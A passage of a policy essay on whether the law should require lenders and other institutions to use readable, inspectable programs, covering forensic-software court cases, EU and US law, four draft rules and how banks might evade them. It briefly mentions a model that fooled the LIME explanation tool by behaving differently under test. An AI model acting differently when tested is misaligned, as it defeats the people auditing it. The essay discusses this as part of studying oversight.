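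These advances weaken Tegmark and Omohundro's worry about timing, because developers can already get useful verified code from models sold to the public. They don't help a hospital decide what good advice is, but it could divide up the work. An AI could write a readable program that calculates doses, with a proof that no dose exceeds the limits set by the hospital's pharmacists, while a language model talks to the patient. A law could reasonably require the dose calculator to be an inspectable program. If it required the same of the chatbot, the hospital would probably have to stop using it, because nobody has yet written a readable program that can replace it.

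## What an inspector can learn by reading a program

Suppose the hospital gets a readable dose calculator and a regulator sends an inspector to read it. How much she learns depends on her expertise, what she wants to know and how long she has. A pharmacist may notice a dangerous dose that a programmer would miss, while the programmer may notice a loop that never ends. So a program is inspectable only for a particular reader, who must be able to use it to answer a particular question correctly in the time available.

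*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that designers should judge an interpretable model by what people can do with it, and that a regulator asking why a bank refused one applicant may need something different from what an engineer needs to find bugs.

### Three programs and three questions

Suppose an inspector has one day to examine three programs that decide loan applications: a ten-line scorecard, a decision tree with 5,000 leaves (the final decisions at the ends of its branches), and a million lines of clear, well-organised code. Can she answer these questions?

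| Question | Ten-line scorecard | Tree with 5,000 leaves | Million lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the program refuse this applicant? | Yes, in a minute | Yes, in a few minutes | Perhaps, with a log of the lines that ran |
| Could an extra missed payment ever help anyone? | Yes, in seconds | Only with software | Probably not |
| Would the people it refuses have repaid? | No | No | No |

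The scorecard is easy to inspect because its lines don't interact. If each of its ten lines has four bands, there are about a million possible applicant profiles (4¹⁰), but the inspector has only 40 numbers to read. She can also judge the line for missed payments without thinking about the other nine.

Tracing one applicant through the tree is nearly as easy, since each path through a well-balanced tree of that size has only 12 or 13 questions. But a missed payment can send two otherwise identical applicants down different branches, with different questions. To be sure that a missed payment never helps an applicant, the inspector would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of leaves. At one pair a second, that would take her 434 eight-hour days. A computer could do it very quickly, so the tree is inspectable for this question, but only with the right software.

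At ten seconds a line, reading the million lines would take almost as long, 347 working days. A text search would quickly find every line that mentions postcodes, but it wouldn't show whether a postcode can change anyone's result, because the value may pass through dozens of other variables before it reaches the decision.

An inspector needs repayment records to answer the last question, because none of the programs contains the answer. The same was true of the scorecard's line for time at an address.

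### Readable steps and predictable behaviour

Anyone who knows a little Python can follow every step of this program:

```
def steps(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
        count = count + 1
    return count
```

A short program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts how many steps it takes to reach 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, but starting from 27 takes 111 and climbs to 9,232 on the way. A reader would be unlikely to guess this without running the program or doing the same arithmetic by hand. Mathematicians have spent decades trying to work out whether the loop ends for every starting number. So a program's steps can be easy to read while its behaviour is very hard to predict. People can also often predict what a program will do without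 being able to read its code, as when they sort a column in a spreadsheet.

Better reading techniques can't remove this difficulty entirely. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) explains that Alan Turing proved no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. Rice's theorem extends this to any question about behaviour that has different answers for different programs.

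No algorithm can determine, for every lending program, whether it ever refuses people because of their race. Suppose a regulator had a checker that could. An engineer could take any unrelated program and write a lending program that first runs the unrelated one and then, if that finishes, refuses everyone of a particular race. The lending program would discriminate only if the unrelated program finishes, so the checker's result would show whether it does. Turing proved that no algorithm can always determine that.

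The theorem rules out only a single method that works on all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, as with the tiny program that set credit-card limits. A checker can also answer "don't know", and a regulator can reject any program that gets that answer. The theorem doesn't apply to scorecards and decision trees, because they have no loops and always finish.

Reading a program can also let an inspector learn far more from each test. Kroll and colleagues point out that if an analyst can show from the code that a program treats a whole class of inputs identically, one test covers the entire class. The inspector could therefore test the 5,000-leaf tree on 5,000 invented applicants, one for each leaf, to learn its decision for every possible applicant. If she ran the same tests on the bank's neural network, she would learn only its decisions for those 5,000 applicants.

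Rice's theorem is not a reason to prefer programs to networks, though. It doesn't apply to the bank's network either, because the network also does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. The network is hard to check because there is an enormous number of cases to search. If engineers replaced it with a million lines of code full of loops, some questions about the system's behaviour could become harder to answer, even if every line were clear.

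### Is disclosure necessary or sufficient?

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair.

Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, is their main example of why reading source code isn't sufficient. It came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could read. Expert reviewers missed it for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding such mistakes missed it too. Kroll and colleagues add that with machine learning, source code shows how the system learned but not the rule it arrived at. A distillation mandate would solve this second problem, because the bank would have to hand over the rule itself as a program.

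Publishing a program would still leave several problems unsolved. A refused applicant can read the bank's published scorecard and still wonder whether the bank used it in her case. If a program makes random choices, as a visa lottery does, an official could rerun flawless code until a friend wins. *Accountable Algorithms* also warns that some systems change after every decision, so the published version is out of date before anyone can study it.

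Disclosure may be unnecessary because cryptography can provide some of the same assurance. For example, the bank could publish a digital fingerprint of its scorecard on 1 January. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would be practically impossible to produce from any other file. If an applicant sues in June, a judge can privately check the scorecard against the fingerprint and recalculate her score. If the fingerprint matches, the bank can't have altered the card after seeing her application. With a zero-knowledge proof, a more advanced tool, the bank could convince her that her score came from that card without showing it to anyone. Kroll and colleagues think secrecy is sometimes worth keeping, because tax cheats who knew what triggers an audit would avoid those triggers.

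These tools establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that the bank chose its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may still be a bad one.

The best reply comes from criminal law. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues argue in *Seeking the Source* that defendants can't properly challenge evidence produced by software unless they can examine the code. They discuss *State v. Chun*, a 2008 New Jersey case in which twenty people accused of drunk driving challenged a breathalyser. Many state laboratories could test such devices only by feeding in samples and looking at the results, but the defence in *Chun* obtained the code.

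The device normally took four readings from two breaths. If they differed too much, it asked for a third breath and was supposed to use all six readings. But a programming error could make it ignore a low reading from the second breath that might have helped the driver. Up to 5% of defendants may have needed a third breath, so a laboratory that tested only the ordinary procedure could easily have missed the fault.

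The same case shows that experts can misread a simple rule. The device averaged the first two readings, averaged the result with the third, and so on. With four readings, the weights are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the last reading counts most. Bellovin and colleagues write that the first reading gets the most weight. The court understood the weighting correctly, and accepted the method because the last air to leave the lungs best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

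Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, offers a different reply to Kroll and colleagues. She argues that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code, so technical guarantees can't rule it out and somebody has to check how outcomes are distributed. Her objection applies as much to a distillation mandate as to cryptography.

Kroll and colleagues' argument is strong against the idea that publication is enough, but weaker against giving inspectors access. They rank testing without seeing the code as the least powerful way to evaluate software, and they want developers to design systems for oversight from the start. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) also rejects the idea that software has to make important decisions incomprehensible. But Kroll and colleagues say they don't want to forbid any particular approach, so they can't be counted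 as supporters of a mandate.

### Experiments with readers

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of Manhattan flats with a model's help.

In one experiment, everyone saw the same flats, the same eight facts about each flat and the same predictions. The model used two of the facts for some people and all eight for others, and only some people could see its arithmetic. The two-fact model started from a constant and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

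In the first experiment, people who saw the simple model's arithmetic were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box followed that model's predictions. On average, people would have done better by copying the model.

The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it at $700,000 more than a flat of the same size with one bathroom. People who could see the model's arithmetic corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

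The second experiment divided all the prices by ten, to match typical American home prices, and got the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates for every flat before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, some people saw a warning when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, those who saw the arithmetic again did worse, but with it they did about as well as the others. The researchers suggest that the numbers distracted people from what was unusual about the flat.

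Even a few numbers can have this effect. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight of the model's weights were the worst at guessing its predictions, and a ten-line scorecard has more than eight numbers.

The participants were members of the public paid between $1 and $2.50, and the experiments used one kind of model for one task, so the results may not hold for professional inspectors. Like loan officers, the participants had a case to decide and a prediction to accept or change, whereas an inspector looks for cases in which the model will fail. The experiments are somewhat encouraging about finding such cases. The researchers chose the three-bathroom flat because they had read the model's weights and could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

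So a bank shouldn't expect its loan officers to catch a scorecard's mistakes just because they can see the points. As the researchers suggest, it could have the officers record their own judgement first and have software flag unusual applications.

### New York's DNA software

New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017, according to ProPublica. FST estimated whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixture from several people, such as the traces on a gun. The medical examiner's office refused for years to let defence experts see the code or run the program. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant evidence but ordered the defence to keep it confidential. She lifted that order in 2017,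 according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, and ProPublica put the code online.

FST's result was a likelihood ratio:

probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability if the suspect didn't

A ratio above 1 points towards the suspect and a ratio below 1 points away. FST calculated one ratio for each of 15 places in the genome and multiplied them together. The defence experts found a function that the office had never disclosed. It left a place out of the calculation if the frequencies of the genetic variants found there added up to at least 97% in any of four reference populations.

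Suppose 14 places give a combined ratio of 50 and the last gives 0.01. Multiplying the two gives 0.5, which points slightly away from the suspect. Without the last place, the result is 50, which the office would have described in court as "moderate" support for the prosecution.

In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran FST with the function on and off to measure how much this mattered. The function discarded data in 104 of the office's own 439 test mixtures. They then compared 40 of those mixtures with 700 people whose DNA wasn't in them, making 28,000 comparisons. They concluded that the function skewed results towards wrongly including innocent people.

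Judging by their detailed figures, the function seems to have had a modest effect. FST wrongly pointed to someone 23 times with the function on and 23 times with it off, though not always to the same people. The number of wrong results that the office would call moderate support or stronger rose from five to nine. Nine is a tiny share of 28,000, but any one of them could matter enormously to a defendant. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the office meant to harm the defence. The office seems to have added the function as a quick fix in 2011, and an official later swore that the change did not affect the program's methodology.

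This is good evidence that reading code can reveal faults. A comment above the function stated in plain English what it did. If a neural network had learned to ignore the same evidence, the experts would have had no function to find. But the New York program was already readable. The obstacle was secrecy, and the remedy was to hand over the code. So the case supports access to code more directly than it supports a ban on models that can't be read.

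The experts also needed to run the program to learn how often the fault made a difference. Reviewers of a rival program, TrueAllele, could at first only read its code and take notes with pen and paper, but they later won the right to a copy they could run, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

Rudin cited FST to the Senate as a reason to test high-stakes algorithms, and quoted a later ruling's statement that estimates of the chance of a wrong conclusion exceeded 50% for mixtures of four or more people. That figure is weak evidence about the hidden function, because the office had tried to validate FST for mixtures of four people but validated it only for mixtures of two or three.

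### When AI reads the code

In 2026 AI found many security flaws that human reviewers had missed. The security journalist Krebs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 100 in a typical month a year earlier, and credited language models with finding so many. By 10 November the company had issued more than 5,100 fixes for the year.

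*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video.

FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. In that table, 65,535 means that no slice owns the part yet. An ordinary frame has only a handful of slices, so none of them gets that number. But an attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, so that the last one does. FFmpeg then treats a part of the picture that doesn't exist as belonging to that slice, and writes data where it shouldn't. Each of these choices looks sensible on its own, and both human reviewers and automated tools that had tested FFmpeg with random video files missed the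 combination.

An inspector of lending software could use the same kind of help, but she might also get the same flood of results. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that of about 95,000 flaws recorded across all software makers in 2026, only 217 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. If an AI reports 1,000 faults in a bank's program, someone still has to work out which ones affect borrowers.

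She also has to decide whether to trust the AI's findings. Carlini and colleagues could check their AI's claims fairly easily, because a standard tool that detects when a program misuses its memory separated the real flaws from the false ones. They also hired security professionals, who gave flaws the same severity rating as the AI in 89% of 198 reports. No tool can provide similar confirmation that a lending rule is unfair.

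Some claims about a lending program are still easy to check. If the AI reports that the tree accepts an applicant with two missed payments but refuses an otherwise identical one with none, the inspector can run both applicants through the tree without having to trust the AI. If the AI reports that no such pair exists, she has to trust it unless it also supplies a proof that a simple checker can verify.

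That makes the choice of AI important. A bank would have a reason to pick a lenient one, and an AI that wrote the program could review its own work poorly. Deliberate faults are a particular worry. Kroll and colleagues cite a back door in Juniper's network security devices that went undetected for years despite expert review.

The regulator could run its own AI and test it on programs in which staff have planted faults. It could also estimate how many faults remain in a program by comparing what two AIs find. Suppose one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 24 are the same. The first has found 80% of the second's faults, so if it finds 80% of all faults, there are about 50 in total. Together the two have found 46, which leaves about four. But this estimate is reliable only if the two AIs miss faults independently. Two models that learned from much the same code may well miss the same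 faults, and more than four would then remain.

Even when an AI reads the program, code that people can also read lets an inspector check the AI's reasons. If the AI claims that line 812 treats a blank employment field as unemployment, she can read that line and the few around it. She can't check the same claim about 40,000 of a neural network's weights by reading them. She may be able to test it with experiments on the network, but she may need another AI to design them. Readable code doesn't have this advantage when the AI only supplies a pair of applicants that exposes a fault, because the pair is just as easy to run through a neural network.

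## How a legal requirement could be worded and evaded

Legislators who want inspectors to have readable code must write a rule that courts can apply and that a bank's lawyers can't easily avoid. European laws come closest to such a rule, but most of them govern how organisations explain decisions or who can see a system, and do little to regulate the form of the model.

### What European law already requires

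France comes closest to having a rule on the form an algorithm must take. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that let public bodies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They objected that a self-learning algorithm could rewrite its own rules, so officials wouldn't know which rules had decided a case. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), but on strict conditions. Whoever is responsible for the algorithm must control it, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail to the person affected, in a form she can understand, how it handled her case. The court concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules can't be the sole basis for a decision unless the people responsible control and approve the revisions.

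The decision doesn't ban neural networks whose weights stay fixed after training, because they don't revise their own rules. But the duty to explain each case in detail might still rule out many of them, depending on whether French courts would accept a list of the most influential factors as detailed enough. The decision applies only when a public body relies solely on an algorithm, so it doesn't cover private banks.

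Private lenders in the EU must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The agency then can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that it only supplies the score and the lender makes the decision.

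The CJEU considered what people can learn about such a decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she should get her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value, which together are more or less a scorecard with her results marked on it. The expert also wanted her to see other scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the information.

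The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied, however complicated its system was. But the firm couldn't comply just by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can do that for its neural network by rerunning an application with, say, lower card debt. So a bank might comply without replacing its network, but it would break this rule if it only gave a refused applicant a million lines of clear code.

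The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. A developer could probably satisfy this with good instructions and an explanation tool, without changing the model's form. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by overriding its output or stopping it. Under Article 86, a person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027.

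In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio, a transparency group, was entitled to the source code of BOSCO, a government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had asked for the code because it believed BOSCO was rejecting people who qualified, but the government refused, citing intellectual property and security. BOSCO applies rules that people wrote, so its code, like that of New York's DNA software, was already readable and only needed to be disclosed. The ruling wouldn't stop a ministry from replacing BOSCO with a neural network, whose source code would reveal far less.

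### What Congress is considering

US rules on refusal notices and on banks' models also don't specify what form a model must take. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the new bills in Congress, which would regulate the most advanced general-purpose models. None of the requirements it describes concerns the form of a model.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' summary from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, also lists incident reports and civil penalties. The MONITOR Act would require developers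 to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which describes the July version, developers would also have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

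Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating how developers build a model. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and on the inputs to development. But a developer could obey those limits and still build a network that nobody can read.

Campaigners haven't asked Congress for readable models either. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory audits by independent evaluators, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, praised the original bill for setting one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without fixing a single testing method in law. This approach makes sense for models that nobody knows how to replace with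 readable code, but it gives Congress little guidance on a bank's loan-default model.

The Senate's *Roadmap for AI Policy* warned that an opaque system may be unacceptable where US law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. Dean Ball quotes this passage in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* and argues that rules requiring neural networks to be perfectly explainable "are unlikely to age well". He thinks networks, like markets, have an order that nobody designed and that may have no simple description. People may have to carry out all of such a system's steps to find out what it will do, as with the short program that keeps halving or tripling a number.

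If Ball is right, banks could not comply with a law that let them keep their networks but required complete explanations. A strict distillation mandate avoids that problem by removing the network. Ball also quotes the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who argues that machine learning probably couldn't have succeeded as it has if it had been limited to things people can understand. This is a strong objection to replacing a chatbot, but a weak one in credit scoring, where readable models usually perform nearly as well.

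### Four drafts

A building code can require brick walls, or it can require walls that hold back a fire for two hours. The brick rule is a design standard, which is easy to check but excludes better materials. The two-hour rule is a performance standard, which lets builders use anything that works but requires a fire test to check.

A law on lending models could be of either kind, or it could leave the model alone and let auditors in. Here are four possible drafts:

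| Rule | Draft wording | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | A lender may decide loan applications only with an inspectable program. | The lender proves that its program qualifies. |
| Rudin's rule | A lender may not decide loan applications with a black-box model unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed. | The wording doesn't say. |
| Performance standard | Of the borrowers whom a lender's model gives a 90% chance of repaying, between 88% and 92% must repay. | The regulator proves that the lender missed the target. |
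| Access duty | A lender must give approved auditors its model, its data and a copy of the system that they can run. | The auditor has to find a fault, and the regulator has to prove that it breaks some other law. |

The design standard would be the easiest for a judge to apply. If the woman whom the bank's network refused went to court, the judge would ask whether the bank's system was an inspectable program, perhaps after hearing from experts who had tried to read it, and whether that program had really made the decision. He wouldn't need to know whether she would have repaid, so the bank would lose if it had used a network, even if the network was right about her. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining "inspectable program".

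Rudin told the Senate what she wanted regulators to aim for, but didn't specify who should prove that the exception applies. A court would usually expect a bank that claims an exception to prove it. Who has to prove it can decide the case. Suppose the law counts a scorecard as equally accurate if it is no more than one percentage point behind. On 10,000 old loans, the bank's network and its best scorecard disagree on 1,000, and the network is right about 535 of those. The network is 0.7 points ahead, but with so few disputed loans the true gap could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3 points. The bank must therefore give up its network if it has to prove that the gap is more than one point, but can keep it if the regulator has to prove that the gap is one point or less.

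A bank would need enough repayment records to show that it meets the performance standard. Even if its estimates were perfect, a bank with 100 borrowers who each had a 90% chance of repaying would miss the target by chance about 40% of the time. With 1,000 such borrowers, it would miss about 3% of the time. A court would have to let small lenders use a wider target or several years of loans. A bank could also meet the target by refusing applicants with short credit records, because their repayment is harder to predict and refused applicants leave no repayment records.

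The access duty burdens the bank least. A court would mostly have to settle disputes about how much the auditor may see, and it could presume that any withheld evidence would have counted against the bank. But if the auditor finds that the network penalises people who have moved recently, the regulator still needs a separate law that forbids this, and it can no longer rely much on federal law if the bank intended no harm.

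### A network behind one line

A bank could comply with the letter of the design standard by keeping its four-line scorecard and adding a fifth line, "risk indicator", for which a neural network supplies a number of points from 0 to 150. Anybody can follow the addition, but the other four lines together can change an applicant's score by only 142 points. If the bank sets the cut-off at 640, the worst possible applicant is accepted if the network gives her 150 points, and the best possible applicant is refused if it gives her none.

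The definition therefore has to cover how the bank computes the inputs as well as what it does with them. A ban on all inputs from neural networks would go too far, because it would also stop the bank from using software that reads the income off a photographed payslip. Rudin's exception for results that humans can easily check suggests where to draw the line. A clerk can check the income against the payslip, but has nothing to check the risk indicator against, because it is a prediction.

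Her rule has the same gap unless "interpretable model" covers the inputs too. The access duty would let the auditor see the bank's own network, but a bank that buys the indicator from a credit agency may not have the model to hand over. Legislators could follow the idea behind the *SCHUFA* ruling and extend the duty to anyone whose score the lender draws strongly on. The performance standard needs no change because it covers the results of the whole system.

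### A billion readable lines

Suppose the bank's network uses ten inputs, and the bank divides each into eight bands, giving 8¹⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. The bank runs the network once on each combination and writes the results as a program with one line per combination, such as "if utilisation is in band 7 and missed payments are in band 2, and so on, refuse". Every line is in plain language, and a clerk with a search tool can find the line that decided any application in seconds. The program makes the same decision as the network on every banded application, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

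If the law required only that a qualified person be able to trace an input to an output, a neural network would qualify. A limit on the number of lines wouldn't prevent this, because the code that runs a neural network can be very short if the weights are in a separate file. The limit would have to count stored numbers too, and even then a bank could write a short program that is very hard to understand.

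A better definition would depend on what readers can work out from the program. The regulator could publish a list of questions, such as whether an extra missed payment could ever help an applicant, and give several independent experts a day to answer them for the bank's program. If ten experts answered 20 questions each and got 190 of the 200 right, the bank would have decent evidence that its program is inspectable. The four-line scorecard would pass easily. The billion-line program would fail if the experts had to read it by eye, but a computer could answer the missed-payment question by comparing all 940 million pairs of lines that differ by one band of missed payments. So the law also has to say which tools the experts may use.

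An auditor under the access duty could use such tools to learn a lot from the billion lines. The program's length doesn't matter for the performance standard.

### The human who signs everything

The first two drafts apply when a lender uses a model to decide applications. A bank could keep its network, have a loan officer approve each recommendation, and say that she makes the decisions. The French decision and Article 22 of the GDPR could be evaded the same way, because both apply only to decisions based solely on an algorithm or automated processing.

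The words "draws strongly" could help here too, but a court would need evidence of how much the officer relies on the network. An officer who handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she has disagreed with the network only four times in 10,000 applications, she is probably not making the decisions. But once banks know that courts count disagreements, they can tell officers to reverse a few recommendations at random.

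A test with planted mistakes would be harder to fake. The regulator could add 50 invented applications to a reviewer's queue, each with an obviously wrong recommendation, and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches two, the network's recommendations are in practice the decisions, and the rule should apply. The SAFE AI Act would face a similar difficulty because it would let the government require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", and someone would have to determine which oversight is meaningful.

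The other two drafts are harder to evade this way. Borrowers repay or default regardless of who signed the form, and an auditor can ask for any model the officer consulted.

### A new model every week

A bank that retrains its model every Monday uses 52 models a year. If it handles 20,000 applications a year, each model decides about 385. The performance standard is then nearly useless for judging any one model, because there are too few loans to measure. If the loans run for three years, the bank will also have gone through another 156 models by the time the results are in. The regulator could still judge the bank's models as a group.

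Under the design standard, someone has to inspect each new program. An inspector can compare two versions of the four-line scorecard by comparing 11 numbers. Decision trees are harder to compare, because a small change in the data can change the first question and rearrange everything below it.

The French approach of requiring people to approve each revision suits this case well. A regulator could save effort by exempting small changes from review, such as those that alter fewer than 0.5% of decisions on a fixed set of test applications. The law should then require each new model to be compared with the last one a person approved, not with the previous week's. Otherwise, a bank that changed 0.4% of the decisions each week could change more than 20% in a year without a review.

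The bank would struggle to apply Rudin's rule every Monday, because it can't repeat its whole search for an interpretable model each week. An exemption could last a year, as long as the bank kept the same inputs and type of model. The access duty would require the bank to keep every version of the model, along with its digital fingerprint, so that an auditor could rerun a case refused last March on the version used at the time.

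### The bank that doesn't want to find a scorecard

Under Rudin's rule, a bank that wants to keep its network has a strong incentive to search badly for an alternative. It could try one old method for an afternoon, get a poor scorecard and claim the exception. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a good enough scorecard exists, and each method has a 30% chance of finding it if it does. After one failure, the chance that it exists is still 41%. After ten failures, it is under 3% if the methods succeed or fail independently. Real methods share many weaknesses, so ten failures would be weaker evidence than this, but still much stronger than one.

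The law could list the methods the bank has to try when searching for an inspectable program, require at least as much staff and computer time as the bank spent on its network, and have the regulator compare the results on loans the bank never saw. Even then, a team that wants the search to fail can prepare the inputs carelessly.

Legislators could instead let outside researchers look for an interpretable model. The regulator would give approved researchers the bank's old loan records with names removed, and if anyone built an interpretable model within the permitted margin, the exemption would end after a transition period. Researchers could then disprove a claim that no such model exists by building one. Rudin's team did something like this when it entered an interpretable model in the 2018 FICO competition.

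A bank could also evade the rule by changing the task. Rudin limits her rule to tabular data, so a bank might ask applicants to describe their finances in a paragraph, use a language model to assess it along with the existing columns of data, and claim that its data were no longer tabular. To stop this, the rule could require the bank to show that the paragraph improves its predictions, since otherwise it doesn't need the language model.

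### Trade secrets

Banks and credit agencies will say that their models are trade secrets, and existing rules differ widely in how they treat this claim. The Conseil constitutionnel held that a French public body can't base a decision on an algorithm alone if it can't disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret.

The CJEU ruled that trade secret claims must be judged case by case, and that an Austrian law generally denying applicants access where a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This procedure might also have helped with the score that CK doubted, because an authority with the real calculation could check the firm's account of it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is more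 generous to developers and would let them remove trade secrets from their public reports.

A design standard makes secrecy more valuable to a bank, because a readable model is easy to steal. An employee could photograph the whole four-line scorecard. But the standard doesn't require publication. The bank could file its program with the regulator, whose staff would have to keep it confidential, as the GDPR already requires of staff at data protection authorities. The experts who tested whether people could read the program would need to accept the same duty.

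Confidential filing protects the bank's investment but leaves applicants dependent on the regulator. If the regulator is short of staff or too friendly with the banks, nobody else can point out a bad rule. A court could therefore give the program to an applicant's expert under a confidentiality order, as the judge in the New York DNA case did at first.

### Gaming a published rule

Another drawback of publication is that applicants can change their behaviour to raise their scores. If the woman who scored 560 on the four-line scorecard knew its bands, she could borrow money from her brother, pay her credit cards down to 60% of their limits the day before the bank checked, and get the loan with 585 points. She could then run the debt up again to repay him.

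If 1,000 people with her score did this, the bank would expect about 53 to default, because that is the usual rate at 585 points. But about 118 would default, since the brothers' money hasn't made anyone more likely to repay. The bank would have to raise its cut-off, which would hurt honest applicants, or measure something harder to fake, such as average utilisation over six months.

Applicants who permanently reduce their debts are safer borrowers, so the bank should want them to know that this helps. The risk of cheating depends on how easily applicants can fake a given characteristic. A seven-year-old account is hard to fake, but an applicant could simply give an old address as her current one.

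Secrecy also gives a simple card only limited protection. Explanations of the kind the CJEU suggested show applicants how different data would have changed the result. A credit-repair company that collected a few dozen of them could probably work out most of the 11 numbers on the card. A complicated network would be harder to reconstruct, but the same explanations could still show applicants that having less credit card debt helps.

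Lenders can game published tests as well. If a regulator publishes the invented applications it will test models on, a bank can train its model to do well on those and behave differently with real people, as the racist model that fooled LIME did. The regulator should keep its test cases secret, change them often, and compare the results with decisions the bank has already made about real applicants.

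## What the requirement would cost and what could replace it

Even if nobody could evade the requirement, it might do more harm than good, because a readable program sometimes makes more mistakes than the model it replaces. But inspectors may also find a serious fault before it hurts anyone. Whether that justifies the extra mistakes depends partly on whether other methods could have found the fault.

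### A break-even calculation

In an example with invented figures, a lender makes a million decisions a year. Its neural network gets 5.0% of them wrong, and a readable program would get 5.5% wrong, which is 5,000 more mistakes. At $1,000 each, the extra mistakes would cost $5 million a year.

The network may also have a hidden fault, such as a quirk that makes it refuse a whole group of good borrowers for years before anyone notices. Say such a failure would cost $300 million, and that inspecting a readable program cuts the chance of one from 4% a year to 1%. The average saving is

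(4% − 1%) × $300 million = $9 million a year

so the program is worth $4 million a year more than it costs. It would break even if it got 5.9% of decisions wrong. If it got 15% wrong, the extra mistakes would cost $100 million, and a hidden failure would have to cost more than $3.3 billion to justify them. Credit scoring is probably closer to the first case, since readable models usually come close to the best ones there. Replacing a chatbot is probably closer to the second, or worse.

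The lender can measure its error rates fairly well, at least among people it lends to, but the chance of a hidden failure is much harder to estimate. A lender with a 4% chance each year would still have a 44% chance of going 20 years without a failure, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. The benefit of inspection is even harder to estimate. People reading the code found the hidden function in New York's DNA software but missed Heartbleed for two years, and a handful of such cases isn't enough to estimate how often inspection finds failures. If inspection cut the chance only from 4% to 3%, it would save $3 million, less than the cost of the extra mistakes.

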